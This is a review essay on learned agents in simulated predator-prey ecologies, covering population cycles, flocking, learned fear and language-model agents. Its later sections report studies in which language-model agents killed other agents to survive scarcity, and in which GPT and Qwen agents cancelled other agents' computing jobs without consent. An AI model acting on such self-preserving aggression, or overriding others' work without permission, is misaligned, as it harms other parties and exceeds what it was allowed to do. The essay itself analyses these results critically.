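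The timing also makes the first explanation doubtful. The predators that started late were still surrounding and chasing prey at step 13,550. Animals initially moved entirely at random, and the share of random moves fell only slowly, so a delay of 500 steps probably did the predators little harm. With one run per case, chance could account for both extinctions.

### Both species learning together

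Yamada, Shawe-Taylor and Fountas (2020), in *Evolution of a Complex Predator-Prey Ecosystem*, trained both species on a 600-by-600 grid. In the simplest version, each species gained new animals in proportion to its numbers, regardless of how well it ate, and hunting affected only how long the predators lived. Animals that moved at random also produced cycles, but irregular ones in which the prey often stayed close to zero for long periods. After training, the cycles became regular, with lower peaks of about 1,200 predators and 800 prey.

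With a second set of trained networks in the same environment, the populations cycled for about 10,000 steps and then settled to a steady level. The same ecological rules can therefore produce either cycles or a steady balance, depending on which policies the animals learn. A researcher who trained once would see only one outcome and might attribute it to learning in general.

In another version, two animals had to be near each other to reproduce. When the animals moved at random, prey numbers kept increasing and the populations did not cycle. When the animals were trained, the populations cycled, but the swings shrank over time. Yamada and colleagues identify these as quasi-cycles, the chance-driven oscillations that McKane and Newman simulated. Learning created cycles here and made the existing cycles in the other version more regular.

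The team also let animals that chose their actions in different ways compete. Prey that kept learning displaced both prey with fixed trained policies and prey that moved at random. Among predators, those that moved at random disappeared, but those that kept learning did no better than those with fixed trained policies. The predators' training had probably levelled off by then, while the prey could still improve.

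Park, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Co-Evolution of Predator-Prey Ecosystems by Reinforcement Learning Agents*, started with 100 predators and 500 prey on a 50 by 50 grid and repeated the main experiment with three random seeds. The trained populations fluctuated around steady levels, whereas populations of randomly moving animals were smaller and had larger swings. When trained policies replaced random movement after 500 steps, the swings became smaller and both populations grew in all three cases. The policies also worked on slightly larger and smaller grids, and when the starting numbers changed by 20 per cent.

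In this simulation, a prey animal dies if it steps onto a predator's square, and prey are penalized only for deaths caused by their own moves. Much of the improvement may therefore come from prey learning not to walk into predators. That would lower the attack rate and steady the populations, as the equations predict. But Park and colleagues always trained both species, so their experiment can't show which species' learning mattered. The populations were less stable when they replaced their training method with deep Q-learning.

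### Does learning by predators stabilise an ecology?

Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, conclude that learning by predators tends to stabilise ecosystems, while learning by prey often causes oscillations and sometimes collapse. They cite four papers for this, including an experiment by Park and colleagues that never trained one species alone and a study by Wang, Cheng and Wang that ran each case only once.

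The third paper, *A reinforcement learning-based predator-prey model* (Wang, Zheng and Wang, 2020), shares two authors with the 2019 experiment. In its model, learning by predators again steadied the populations, while learning by prey made them oscillate and put the predators at greater risk. But the predators were most numerous and most stable when both species learned, whereas in 2019 there were fewer predators when both learned than when either learned alone. The remaining paper is by Olsen and Fraczkowski (2015). These papers are thin support for a general rule, especially since two of them share authors but report different results when both species learn.

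The number of parameter settings matters as much as the number of runs. In the running example, doubling the attack rate turns a steady balance into cycles only when K is between 30 and 60. Below that range the populations are steady both before and after the predators improve, and above it they cycle in both cases. An experiment at one setting might therefore show no effect of predator learning, even if learning destabilises the populations at another. The 2019 comparison used one grid size and one pair of reproduction rates.

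Whether predators and prey both survive can depend heavily on which policies the agents learn. In a bachelor's thesis from Leiden University, *Ecosystem Simulation for Environmental Policies using Reinforcement Learning*, Lopez Ruiz (2026) used tabular Q-learning on a 150 by 150 grid and trained predators and prey in turn against an opponent with a fixed policy. He tested three pairs of trained policies, each with 50 random seeds for 2,000 steps. With the first pair, both species survived in 31 of the 50 runs, and the predators died out in the other 19. After one more round of training, the predators hunted across the whole grid and usually ate too many prey. Both species survived in only 4 runs, and both died out in 25.

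The third pair, from a different training run, kept both species alive in 48 of 50 simulations because the prey crowded into one corner of the grid, where predators could approach from fewer directions, and the predators learned to gather there. Lotka-Volterra equations with a carrying capacity and parameters taken from the simulation's rules assume that the animals mix evenly, so they predicted about 1.3 predators at equilibrium, while the simulation sustained about 150. Lopez Ruiz judged the remaining fluctuations to be noise, not predator-prey cycles.

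Testing one pair of policies with 50 seeds measures how reliably those policies keep both species alive, but not how often training would produce such policies. On that question, the thesis has only three results from two training runs. A convincing test of whether learning stabilises an ecology would repeat the training many times with only predators learning, only prey learning and both learning, at settings on each side of the Hopf threshold. It would also include animals that act randomly and animals that follow simple hand-written rules.

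### Three species that chase one another

*Decoding species coexistence* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated three species in which A eats B, B eats C and C eats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. Earlier simulations had shown that all three can coexist if they move slowly, but that one soon dies out if they move fast. The species form spiral waves that grow larger with faster movement. When a wave becomes about as large as the grid, one species disappears. Its predator then has no food and its prey has no enemy, so a second species soon dies out.

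Jiang and colleagues let each species learn when to move. An animal observes how many of its four neighbours are prey and how many are predators, and then chooses a number λ from −3 to 3. This sets its rate of movement to

ε = ε₀ exp(2λ)

where ε₀ is the baseline rate. The fastest choice is about 400 times the baseline, and the slowest is about a four-hundredth of it. All members of a species share one Q-table and earn 2 points for eating and 0.5 for each round they survive. They first move at random until the tables stop changing, and then follow the finished tables.

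At each baseline rate, the team ran 1,000 simulations on a 100 by 100 grid. With fixed movement, extinction became almost certain at high rates. With learned movement, the probability of extinction stayed below 10 per cent at every rate tested. Animals learned to move away quickly when predators were next to them and to stay put when only prey were next to them. The mixture of very fast and very slow animals broke up the spiral waves.

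The three species had identical rules and rewards but settled at different densities. Their tables differed mainly in how the animals responded to two neighbouring prey and no predators. Over 6,000 runs, the six possible density rankings were about equally common. Chance in training therefore determined which species was most abundant, but rarely whether all three survived.

The result depends on the rewards and on all three species learning. When one species had a high reward for survival and another had a high reward for eating, at least one species died out in about 68 per cent of runs. When only A learned, it became dominant but sometimes ate all of B. C, which eats A, then had no predators left, so it multiplied and wiped out A.

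This is good evidence that learned movement can keep three species coexisting. It is weaker evidence about co-learning, because the animals learned while all of them moved at random, and their tables then stayed fixed. The learned rule is also simple enough to write by hand. An earlier model with a hand-written rule for moving away from hostile surroundings also allowed species to coexist at high rates of movement, although Jiang and colleagues argue that it suppressed the spiral waves less effectively. Some of the benefit might come from the mixture of speeds alone. Assigning the same mixture of speeds without regard to the animals' neighbours would test this.

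### Wolves and chamois in the Alps

Most of these simulations use invented species. *Agent-based ecosystem modeling with deep reinforcement learning* (Strannegård, Palka and colleagues, 2026) instead models wolves, chamois (a goat-like animal of the Alps) and the vegetation that chamois eat. The animals learned their behaviour through deep reinforcement learning. The team evaluated the model by pattern-oriented modelling, which checks a simulation against several observed patterns at once and is a stricter test than matching one population curve.

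*Predicting Ecosystem Resilience Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 preprint, describes a model of wolves and chamois tested on ten alpine ecosystems. The simulated animals coexisted over long periods in several landscapes, and their behaviour broadly resembled that of real ones. The team compared the model with field data on population dynamics, life histories and social interactions, and also used it to explore the effects of habitat loss, hunting and heat stress.

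The learned model outperformed a hand-written, rule-based one. This supports using learning to build realistic models, particularly where nobody knows which rules the animals follow. But the comparison used only one hand-written model, and better rules might close the gap. It also does not show whether learning itself made the populations more stable, since a model that matches real ecosystems should reproduce their instability too. Forecasts for hotter or more heavily hunted landscapes need further evidence, because simulated animals that learned to behave realistically under present conditions may respond to new ones differently from real wolves and chamois.

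## Swarming, hunting and fear in learned agents

Simulated animals have learned to swim in schools, hunt in groups, hide behind walls and avoid predators. How much of this behaviour counts as emergent depends on what the designer built into the reward and the rules of the simulation.

### The selfish herd

In 1971 the biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed that animals can crowd together without cooperating, because each animal under attack tries to put others between itself and the predator. He measured an animal's risk by its domain of danger, the area closer to it than to any other animal. If a predator appears at a random spot and takes the nearest prey, an animal with a smaller domain is safer. *Evolution of swarming behavior is shaped by how predators attack* (2013) tests this idea, known as the selfish herd hypothesis, on digital prey.

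Suppose frogs sit around a pond, and a snake surfaces at a random point on the bank and eats the nearest frog. A frog whose neighbours are 10 metres away on each side is the nearest frog along 10 metres of bank. If it hops into a 4-metre gap between two other frogs, that stretch shrinks to 2 metres, and its old neighbours each become the nearest frog along another 5 metres. The snake still eats one frog, so crowding shifts the risk from one animal to another without reducing the total.

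Some flocking simulations reward agents for staying together. In *Learning to flock through reinforcement* (2019), the agents' goal was to keep contact with their neighbours. The paper acknowledges that this goal stands in for a more basic one, such as avoiding predators, and raises the question of whether agents would align if they were rewarded only for lowering their risk. In *Learning to flock in open space by avoiding collisions and staying together* (2025), agents learned to avoid both separation and crowding. At short range they matched their neighbours' headings, and at longer range they did this while also moving closer. Matching headings was not rewarded, so it was emergent, unlike staying together. There were also no predators, so a well-aligned flock is not in itself evidence that prey have learned to protect themselves.

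### Flocking to distract a predator

In *Emergent Escape-based Flocking Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Hahn, Phan and colleagues rewarded fish only for surviving. A fish earned 1 point per step and lost 1,000 if the predator caught it. Ten fish and one predator swam in a square whose opposite edges join. The fish swam at a constant speed and chose only how far to turn. One fish learned at a time, and its network was copied to all the others after each episode.

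The fish formed clusters similar to those of Boids, a 1987 flocking program in which each animal steers towards its neighbours, matches their heading and avoids crowding them. The learned clusters were less well aligned. Clustering helped the fish because the predator was scripted to pick a random fish within a certain distance and follow it for a while. A fish in a group of ten was therefore chosen one time in ten, while a fish alone near the predator was always chosen. The reward did not include flocking, but, as Hahn and colleagues say, the rules made it advantageous.

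The fish that learned to flock died sooner than fish that followed a hand-written rule to turn directly away from the predator and ignore one another, and the predator caught more of them. Hahn and colleagues suggest that the learners were stuck in a Nash equilibrium. All the fish would live longer if they scattered, but a single fish that leaves the swarm becomes an easier target. Because only one fish changed its behaviour at a time, training could not move the whole group to the better strategy. Ritz, Hohnstein and colleagues report in *Towards Ecosystem Management from Greedy Reinforcement Learning in a Predator-Prey Setting* that Hahn's team confirmed by experiment in a 2020 follow-up that swarming was an equilibrium in this setting. They add that Hahn's team attributed part of the poor survival to using the learned policies in groups larger than the ten fish used in training.

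Fish that flee in the same direction can look like a flock. To rule out this explanation, Hahn and colleagues fixed the predator in one place, and the fish still gathered as far away as possible and circled there. This test is weak because a square with joined opposite edges has only one point farthest from the predator, so fish that ignored one another would also crowd around it.

In *Reinforcement Learning Agents acquire Flocking and Symbiotic Behaviour in Simulated Ecosystems*, Sunehag, Liu and colleagues (2019) tried to leave out any rule that directly encouraged coordination. Their food chain had a top predator, a middle predator and prey, and each agent learned independently. They used a three-dimensional physics simulation with tens of agents and a flat grid with up to thousands. They report substantial coordination within and between species. Agents could sense and act only at short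 range, which the researchers consider one of the conditions that make grouping worthwhile.

### Flocking from survival pressure alone

Li, Li and Zhao (2023), in *Predator-prey survival pressure is sufficient to evolve swarming behaviors*, also removed the distractible predator. Three predators and ten prey learned at the same time. When a predator touched a prey animal, the predator gained 1 point and the prey lost 1. Both species received a small penalty for accelerating and turning. Caught prey stayed in the simulation, and contact worked like a steady drain of energy.

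Over 2,000 training episodes, the distance from each prey animal to its nearest neighbour fell from 22 to about 19 per cent of the greatest possible distance. The alignment of neighbours' headings, measured on a scale from 0 to 1 where random headings give 0.64, rose from 0.65 to 0.82 and reached about 0.96 in established flocks. Neither measure changed when the prey trained without predators. This control also included the penalty for turning, so a preference for swimming straight can't explain the alignment by itself.

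The alignment is much clearer than the crowding. The starting distance of 22 per cent is about what ten randomly scattered animals would have, and training reduced it by only a seventh. Prey that could see only a third of the way across the arena stayed at a distance of about 20.5 per cent and an alignment of 0.75. Li and colleagues also don't compare how often predators caught flocking and solitary prey, so their results can't show that flocking worked as a defence.

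Some of the behaviour depended on extra rewards. In a walled arena, prey swam in a circle only if they lost 0.1 points for touching a wall. Without this penalty, they gathered along the edges. The circling is emergent, since the penalty doesn't specify a circle, but survival pressure alone did not produce it.

### What the herding prey were doing

*Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards*, which shares three authors with the 2023 experiment, used nearly the same rewards and looked for a mechanism behind the collective behaviour. The trained prey aligned with or without predators, but moved closer together only when predators were present.

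To find out why, the team added a virtual prey animal that the other prey couldn't see. They placed it at each point in the arena and recorded how sharply the trained network would make it turn. The turning direction changed abruptly along the boundaries where two predators are equally near. The prey settled on these lines, stayed close to them when the predators moved, and returned after a disturbance. In three standard flocking models, the animals were about twice as far from the lines.

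This suggests that the herd forms mostly because each prey animal heads for the line midway between predators, rather than because the prey seek one another's company. The retraining experiments partly support this. Prey still grouped when the team removed their information about neighbours' headings, but all coordination disappeared when it removed relative positions. The position of the nearest predator had the largest influence on turning.

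The alignment that remains without predators is harder to interpret. Each network receives a list of predators' positions relative to the prey, with zeros in the empty places, but a zero also means that a predator is exactly where the prey is. In another test, the team set the position to zero on purpose so that every prey animal would perceive a predator on top of it. When the researchers remove all the predators, the prey may therefore behave as if under attack. They could end up with similar headings because they all respond to the same false signal, without paying attention to their neighbours. Training a network with a separate signal for "no predator" would settle the question.

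### Hunting together and holding back

Tsutsui, Tanaka and colleagues (2024) argue in *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning* that cooperative hunting doesn't require elaborate cognition, even when it looks planned, as when one predator chases the prey and another cuts off its escape. A simple rule can be enough to produce different roles. If each of two predators approaches the prey from whichever side its partner has left open, an observer would see a chaser and a blocker, even though neither predator has a plan or a model of its partner's intentions.

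Whether such a hunt is emergent depends partly on who receives the reward. If all the predators earn points for every catch, the designer has already given them a reason to cooperate, though the positions they take up may still be emergent. If only the predator that makes the catch earns points, joint hunting has to benefit each predator individually. Some versions of the pursuit benchmark build in cooperation more directly than a shared reward does, by requiring two predators to touch the prey at once.

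Li and colleagues' predators earned points only for their own contacts. They sometimes swam into the middle of a flock, scattered it and then chased an isolated animal. They often caught prey at the edge of a flock. When a chased animal joined a flock, the predator sometimes slowed down and stopped, which Li and colleagues call confusion. But they describe these behaviours from individual episodes and don't count how often they occurred. Each predator could also perceive at most six prey at a time, which may itself make it hard to follow one animal into a crowd.

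A predator can also learn when not to hunt. Ritz and colleagues trained a single predator whose only reward was 10 points per catch. It first learned to catch prey that couldn't breed, starting with motionless ones and moving on to faster ones. It then faced one to three breeding prey, each of which copied itself after 100 steps if no predator was near. The episode continued even if the predator had eaten them all. The predator learned to spare the first prey animal until it had reproduced.

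The predator wasn't rewarded directly for restraint, but if it ate the last prey, it earned nothing for the rest of the episode. The discount factor also mattered, and Ritz and colleagues varied it between 0.97 and 0.999. The result applies to a predator without competitors. If several predators hunt the same prey, one that holds back may leave the food for another.

### Hiding behind walls

In *Learning Complex Spatial Behaviours in ABM*, Olmez, Birks and Heppenstall (2022) trained prey with PPO in a three-dimensional arena with barriers. Prey earned 1 point for each good item they collected, and lost 0.2 for a bad item and 1 when the predator caught them. The scripted predator wandered at random until a prey animal came into view, then chased it. The team tested each set of trained prey 50 times.

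| Prey trained | Good items collected | Times caught | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 580,000 steps with a predator | 327 | 55 | 207 |
| 1 million steps with a predator | 779 | 73 | 565 |
| 1 million steps without a predator | 1,477 | 102 | 1,274 |

All three tests included the predator. Prey that had trained longer with it collected more food, but the predator also caught them more often, probably because they moved around more. Prey that had never met a predator scored highest. Compared with them, prey that had trained with a predator for a million steps were caught 29 fewer times but collected almost 700 fewer items of food. A catch subtracted only as much reward as one item of food added, so training had not found the best policy for the reward. In nature, being caught usually kills an animal, so such caution could be worthwhile.

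The evidence for hiding comes from video recordings, which Olmez and colleagues stopped whenever predator and prey met and examined frame by frame. In one sequence, a prey animal moves to the far side of a barrier as the predator approaches. In another, the prey dodges so that the predator runs into a wall. Hiding would be emergent in the sense that the reward includes avoidance but not hiding, although the team had listed it in advance as an expected behaviour and added barriers to make it possible. Prey that wander around an arena with barriers will also end up behind one by chance. To show that prey learned to hide, the researchers would need to measure how much time they spend out of the predator's sight, and compare that with the time for prey trained without a predator. The researchers acknowledge that there is no agreed method for identifying such behaviour, and that two prey animals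 that appeared to cooperate may have done so by coincidence.

### When fear evolved and when it didn't

In the simulation by Kanagawa and Doya, animals inherit the weights that set how rewarding different experiences are. For prey, a negative weight for seeing predators works like an inborn fear, and a positive weight for seeing other prey works like a social reward.

In five runs under the standard conditions, each with a different random seed, eating became rewarding in both species and moving became rewarding in prey. Most prey evolved fear in three of the runs. In the other two, most prey evolved a positive weight for seeing predators, together with a strong social reward. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that staying in a group may have made individual avoidance less necessary for these prey.

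In one run, the prey split into two family lines about halfway through the 10.24 million steps. Members of one line mostly had positive weights for predators and lived in larger groups. Members of the other were more fearful and solitary, and turned more sharply when a predator was close. The fearful line became the larger of the two between 8 and 9 million steps.

The fear reward depends only on what an animal sees in front of it, so prey can stop the unpleasant signal by looking away, whether or not they escape. Looking away usually also points the animal in a safe direction, which makes it hard to distinguish from fleeing. The team measured the difference in force between the two sides of the body, which shows turning but not how far the prey fled.

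Stronger predators produced more fear in prey. When the team widened the predators' mouths so that they could catch prey from more angles, prey evolved more negative weights for predators and more positive ones for other prey. With the widest mouths, the predators' average weight for eating became negative, which Kanagawa and Doya think may have kept them from overhunting. In the run where predators died out, their weights for eating and seeing prey had been high just before the prey population crashed. This is weak evidence for evolved restraint, because it comes from one run and the team had only five others with wide mouths.

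Extra food did not have a simple effect on fear. In the richest habitat, most prey evolved a positive weight for predators, even though it had more predators than the standard habitat. But the analysis included only 5 of the 13 runs there, because populations died out more often, and fear may have evolved differently in the excluded runs. In the poorest habitat, more prey evolved to dislike one another, probably because animals that feed together compete for food.

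Fear also did not evolve when Kanagawa and Doya replaced the predators with stationary pitfalls. An agent that fell into one lost 10 units of energy, as much as ten items of food provide. The team reported five of its seven runs, and in all five, agents evolved a positive weight for seeing pitfalls and a negative one for seeing one another. Agents ate less of the food around the pitfalls, so it accumulated there, which made approaching them risky but often worthwhile.

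Kanagawa and Doya conclude that actively hunting predators play an important role in the evolution of fear. Their control with pitfalls is consistent with this but doesn't isolate hunting, because pitfalls stood still, rarely killed outright, never multiplied and had food around them. Testing a stationary trap that always killed, or a moving one that did little damage, would show which difference mattered. The result for social rewards is more informative, because agents evolved to like company in most runs with predators under standard conditions but to dislike it in every run with pitfalls. This fits the idea that animals group because of predators.

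### Tens of thousands of agents

Small simulations may miss behaviour that needs space or large numbers of agents. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) simulated worlds ranging from 64 by 64 to 1,024 by 1,024 squares, with more than 60,000 agents in the largest. The agents had no reward. Each had a small neural network without memory, which its offspring inherited with random changes. Agents that gathered enough water, energy and building material could reproduce. An agent could also attack, killing every agent in a block of nine squares in front of it. Dead agents left their resources behind for others to eat.

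The team compared sighted agents, which saw the 7 by 7 block of squares around them, with blind agents, which sensed only the resources on their own square and the direction they faced. Each comparison used four random seeds.

| Map | Sighted: share of actions that were attacks | Sighted: kills per attack | Blind: share of actions that were attacks | Blind: kills per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
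| 1,024 × 1,024 | 1.5% | 0.73 | 6.5% | 0.24 |
| 512 × 512 | 1.5% | 0.75 | 4.5% | 0.38 |
| 256 × 256 | 1.4% | 0.76 | 2.1% | 0.69 |
| 128 × 128 | 1.1% | 0.78 | 1.1% | 0.86 |

The blind figures for the smallest map leave out a run in which the agents died out. Attacks rose to 56 per cent of actions as the agents died, which distorts the average that Bejjani and colleagues report.

Sighted agents killed with about three-quarters of their attacks on every map. On the two largest, they attacked less often and more accurately than blind agents, which the team interprets as specialised predation. On the smaller maps, this advantage shrank or disappeared. Blind agents sometimes gathered in dense clusters, where an attack in any direction is likely to hit, so a high kill rate can result from crowding as well as skill. The figures also don't show whether killers ate what their victims left behind. When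 the team halved attack damage, so that a kill took two hits, agents attacked less and populations grew. The amount of killing therefore depends on how deadly the designer makes an attack.

On larger maps, agents also learned more reliably to walk inland from the water, feed on resources there and return. Agents with a compass did this in all four runs on each map of 256 by 256 or larger, but in only two of four on the smallest. To test whether a large map just behaves like the average of many small ones, Bejjani and colleagues compared 4 large worlds with 64 small ones that had the same total area. Agents learned to forage inland in all the large worlds, and none of these worlds died out, while many of the small ones did.

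This comparison doesn't rule out a simpler explanation. Suppose a large world behaved like 16 separate small ones, each with an even chance of dying out. The large world would die out only if all 16 did, or about once in 65,000 times. One successful group could also spread into areas where others had failed. A fairer test would compare the large world with sets of 16 small worlds, counting a set as extinct only if every world in it died out.

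### Learned defences and the equations

Hiding is the closest match to the refuge term in the equations, but only a rough one. In the experiment by Olmez and colleagues, prey trained with a predator for a million steps were caught 29 per cent less often than prey trained without one, as if 29 per cent of them were in a refuge. That would raise the Hopf threshold in the running example from K = 60 to about 84. But the prey trained with a predator also collected 47 per cent less food. If births depended on food, the loss of births would be larger than the 40 per cent loss in frightened sparrows. A model of these prey would need both the protection of a refuge and the lower birth rate in the fear model of Wang and colleagues.

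Learned flocks match the group-defence terms less well than they seem to. Those terms assume that a dense group reduces the number of prey each predator catches. Hamilton's herd leaves the total catch unchanged, and so also the functional response, the curve relating a predator's consumption to prey density. In the experiment by Hahn and colleagues, the predator caught more fish when they flocked than when they simply fled, the opposite of a group defence. *Predator confusion is sufficient to evolve swarming behavior* (2012) provides the best match. Its simulated predators were less effective when faced with many moving prey, the prey evolved to swarm, and the functional response changed shape. Because the simulation had confusion built in, it shows that confusion can cause group defence but not that predators will become confused.

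The fear term has a clearer counterpart. In the equations, more predators mean more fear, and Kanagawa and Doya found that more dangerous predators led to stronger fear. But their prey could also evolve to live in groups without fear, and two such lines coexisted for millions of steps. A single value of k, the strength of fear, can't represent this, so an equation would need two types of prey, like the vulnerable and defended algae that Yoshida and colleagues modelled.

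The predator that learned to spare its last prey behaves like predators with Holling's type III response, which barely hunt a scarce species. But type III predators follow a fixed rule, while the learned predator's restraint depends on how heavily it discounts future meals.

None of these equations can represent prey gathering midway between predators. The safest place for the prey moves whenever the predators do, but the equations contain only the densities of the two species, not their positions.

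## Language models placed in simulated ecologies

In some simulations, language models control the animals. These models are trained to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of human writing, and usually trained further to follow instructions. Agents trained by reward start out acting at random, but a language model can act sensibly from the first step because of its earlier training.

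### From state to text to action

Jimenez-Romero, Yegenoglu and Blum (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Powered by Large Language Models*, connected OpenAI's GPT-4o to NetLogo, software that also runs the wolf-sheep model. At each step, the software sends GPT-4o a prompt describing what an animal can sense, such as nearby food or scent trails. GPT-4o returns an action in a fixed format, which the software turns into a move. The next prompt describes the new situation.

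The model doesn't change during the simulation, so a simulated animal remembers only what the next prompt repeats. The simulated ants in this study had no memory. Their prompts spelled out rules for following trails and picking up food, so the model only had to apply them. The prompts for simulated birds described flocking in general terms and left the details to the model.

If fish trained only to survive form a school, something in the simulation made schooling useful for survival. A language model may flock because its prompt mentions flocking and it has read how birds do it, even if flocking brings no benefit in that world, so its flocking is weaker evidence that the behaviour is useful there.

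### Sharing, killing and poison

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested eight models in a 30-by-30 grid world based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which agents gather food on a grid. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying put or sending a message used 1, and reproducing used 150. Each food source gave 50 units, and agents died when their energy ran out. An agent could also give energy to a neighbour, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt explained these rules but set no goal, and included the agent's notes from the last three steps.

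The team first studied reproduction where food was plentiful, using only GPT-4o-mini because growing populations were expensive to run. With sharing and attacking switched off, the population grew exponentially for 200 steps. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the agents have an intrinsic drive to reproduce. But the prompt listed reproduction among six possible actions, so an agent choosing at random would also reproduce, on average about six steps after it became able to. The team compared the agents' movements with a random walk but did not compare their reproduction with random choice.

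A longer run allowed every action and capped the population at 60. GPT-4o agents shared often and occasionally attacked, while Gemini 2.5 Flash agents shared less when they attacked more. GPT-4.1-mini agents often tried to reproduce and rarely shared.

The test of extreme scarcity used a different set-up, in which two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. An agent that stood still could live for about 20 steps, and killing the other could at most double that. The team repeated the test with one extra sentence in the prompt: "You are a player in a simulation game."

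In another test, an agent was prompted to collect treasure to the north within 20 steps. In one version the path was safe. In the other it crossed a poison zone, and the prompt included a warning that stepping on poison would soon kill the agent.

| Model | Attacked, no food | Attacked, "game" prompt | Shared, no food | Shared, "game" prompt | Obeyed despite poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 17% | 33% |
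| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 83% |

All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, so each is probably based on only six trials. The abstract reports attack rates above 80 per cent in "the strongest models", but only GPT-4o reached that level. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked.

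GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83 to 17 per cent when it was told it was in a game. Masumori and Ikegami interpret this as a sign that its attacks reflect a real survival instinct, but the drop is equally consistent with a model that plays whatever part the prompt suggests. It could also be due to chance. With six trials per condition, a gap at least that large would appear about 8 per cent of the time if telling the model about the game made no difference.

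On the safe path, every model except GPT-4o-mini obeyed the instruction in all trials, and GPT-4o-mini obeyed in half. When the path crossed poison, four models obeyed in only a third of trials. They may have turned back for the sake of the task rather than to preserve themselves, because a dead agent can't collect treasure. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always went ahead, but advanced only 6.7 squares on average, compared with 12.7 to 14 on the safe path. The poison probably killed them, so the models that turned back may have judged the task correctly.

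Masumori and Ikegami conclude that all the models made survival-oriented decisions of some kind. That is hard to reconcile with the behaviour of GPT-4.1, which neither attacked nor shared in the scarcity test and always walked into the poison. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

### Stocking a sealed habitat

In another kind of test, the model manages an ecology from outside. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 text games whose hidden rules players have to discover by trying things. One of them, *Ecosphere*, gives the player a budget of 150 to stock a habitat with plants, animals and microbes. The player then seals the habitat, and a simulation with no randomness runs for 30 days. Surviving snails, shrimp and water fleas score 4 points each, up to a limit, and minnows and newts score 20.

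The player has to work out which species eat which. Snails and shrimp both eat moss, but shrimp feed first, so they can starve the snails. Newts hunt both. One newt keeps shrimp numbers low enough for the snails to survive, so adding a predator can save a species it eats. Minnows hunt only shrimp, and the best plan leaves them out even though they are worth as much as newts. Too many grazers cause the plant population to collapse, and waste and corpses produce poisonous gas unless there are enough microbes to clear it.

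Predators can't catch a species once fewer than five of its members remain. This rule works like a refuge that protects a fixed number of prey in the equations. It stops predators from eating the last animals, but competition or gas can still kill them.

Each agent played three separate trials of five attempts. The scores below are percentages of the best possible result, which is 339 points.

| Player | Best attempt, average of three trials | Standard deviation between trials | Average of all attempts |
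|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 85.0 | – | 59.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 80.1 | 19.6 | 35.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 79.9 | 5.7 | 57.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash in OpenCode | 77.1 | 15.3 | 55.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 with written reflections | 76.3 | 21.7 | 46.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 with no memory between attempts | 75.1 | 6.6 | 56.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 69.4 | 18.8 | 44.4 |

Claude Code and OpenCode are harnesses, programs that run a model, store its records and let it use tools. The human figure is the highest score among 21 to 30 college students, while each agent's figure is an average, so the table favours the human. The three Claude Code trials had a mean of 80.1 and a standard deviation of 19.6, so at least one must have scored above 90. Li and colleagues checked 11 set-ups for rule discovery, and only Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and Gemini 3.5 Flash in OpenCode found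 the best plan, though possibly after the five scored attempts.

Ecosphere is meant to test learning from experience, but Claude Opus 5 did almost as well when it had no memory of earlier attempts. Kimi K3 averaged 69.4 without memory and 45.3 in OpenCode, which kept earlier attempts. With only three trials each, these differences are uncertain, but much of the skill apparently came from general knowledge or from reasoning within a single attempt. The game uses real animal names and a fairly realistic food web, so training text about ponds already gives a model part of the answer.

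### Wolves and rabbits

Few studies use language models to control explicit predators and prey. The closest is *Jevolution*, by Huang, Hooda and Gupta (2026), which starts with 70 rabbits and 8 wolves on a 64 by 64 map. A model called Jev controls both species, and its provider describes it as a decision model that was not trained to generate text, so the study isn't quite a test of language models. Jev chooses from a list of legal actions, and the simulation finds the routes.

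Huang and colleagues tested whether rabbits do better when they can send signals such as "danger" and "food". They ran six pairs of 90-second simulations, with signals on in one simulation of each pair and off in the other. There were on average 0.7 fewer rabbits with signals on, with an uncertainty range from 5.4 fewer to 4.2 more. They conclude that they can't tell from this experiment whether signals help or harm.

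The researchers also warn against reading Lotka-Volterra dynamics into the population curves, because new rabbits and wolves arrive from outside and a species that dies out can return. Another complication is that the simulation keeps running while the model generates a decision. The 12 runs together made about ten requests a second, close to the limit the researchers had set. If the 78 starting animals shared those requests equally, each could act on a new decision only about every eight seconds. If the population doubled, each animal would wait twice as long, so crowding would slow the animals' reactions for reasons unrelated to ecology.

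### Groups that share a resource

AI agents in offices can compete for shared resources, as predators compete for shared prey. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving several users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The comparison covered 77 scenarios in four settings, including a clinic's appointment calendar and a group food order. In every setting, the teams did worse overall than the single agent.

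The setting closest to an ecology gave 4 to 16 researchers a shared computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30 per cent of the best possible value when they could message one another and 7 per cent when they could not, compared with 64 per cent for a coordinator. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12 per cent with messages, 2 per cent without and 32 per cent for a coordinator.

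Besides overuse, many agents did nothing, and others spent the budget on jobs that never finished. As teams grew from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other agents' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so it sometimes helped the group, as it can when it frees resources for more valuable work.

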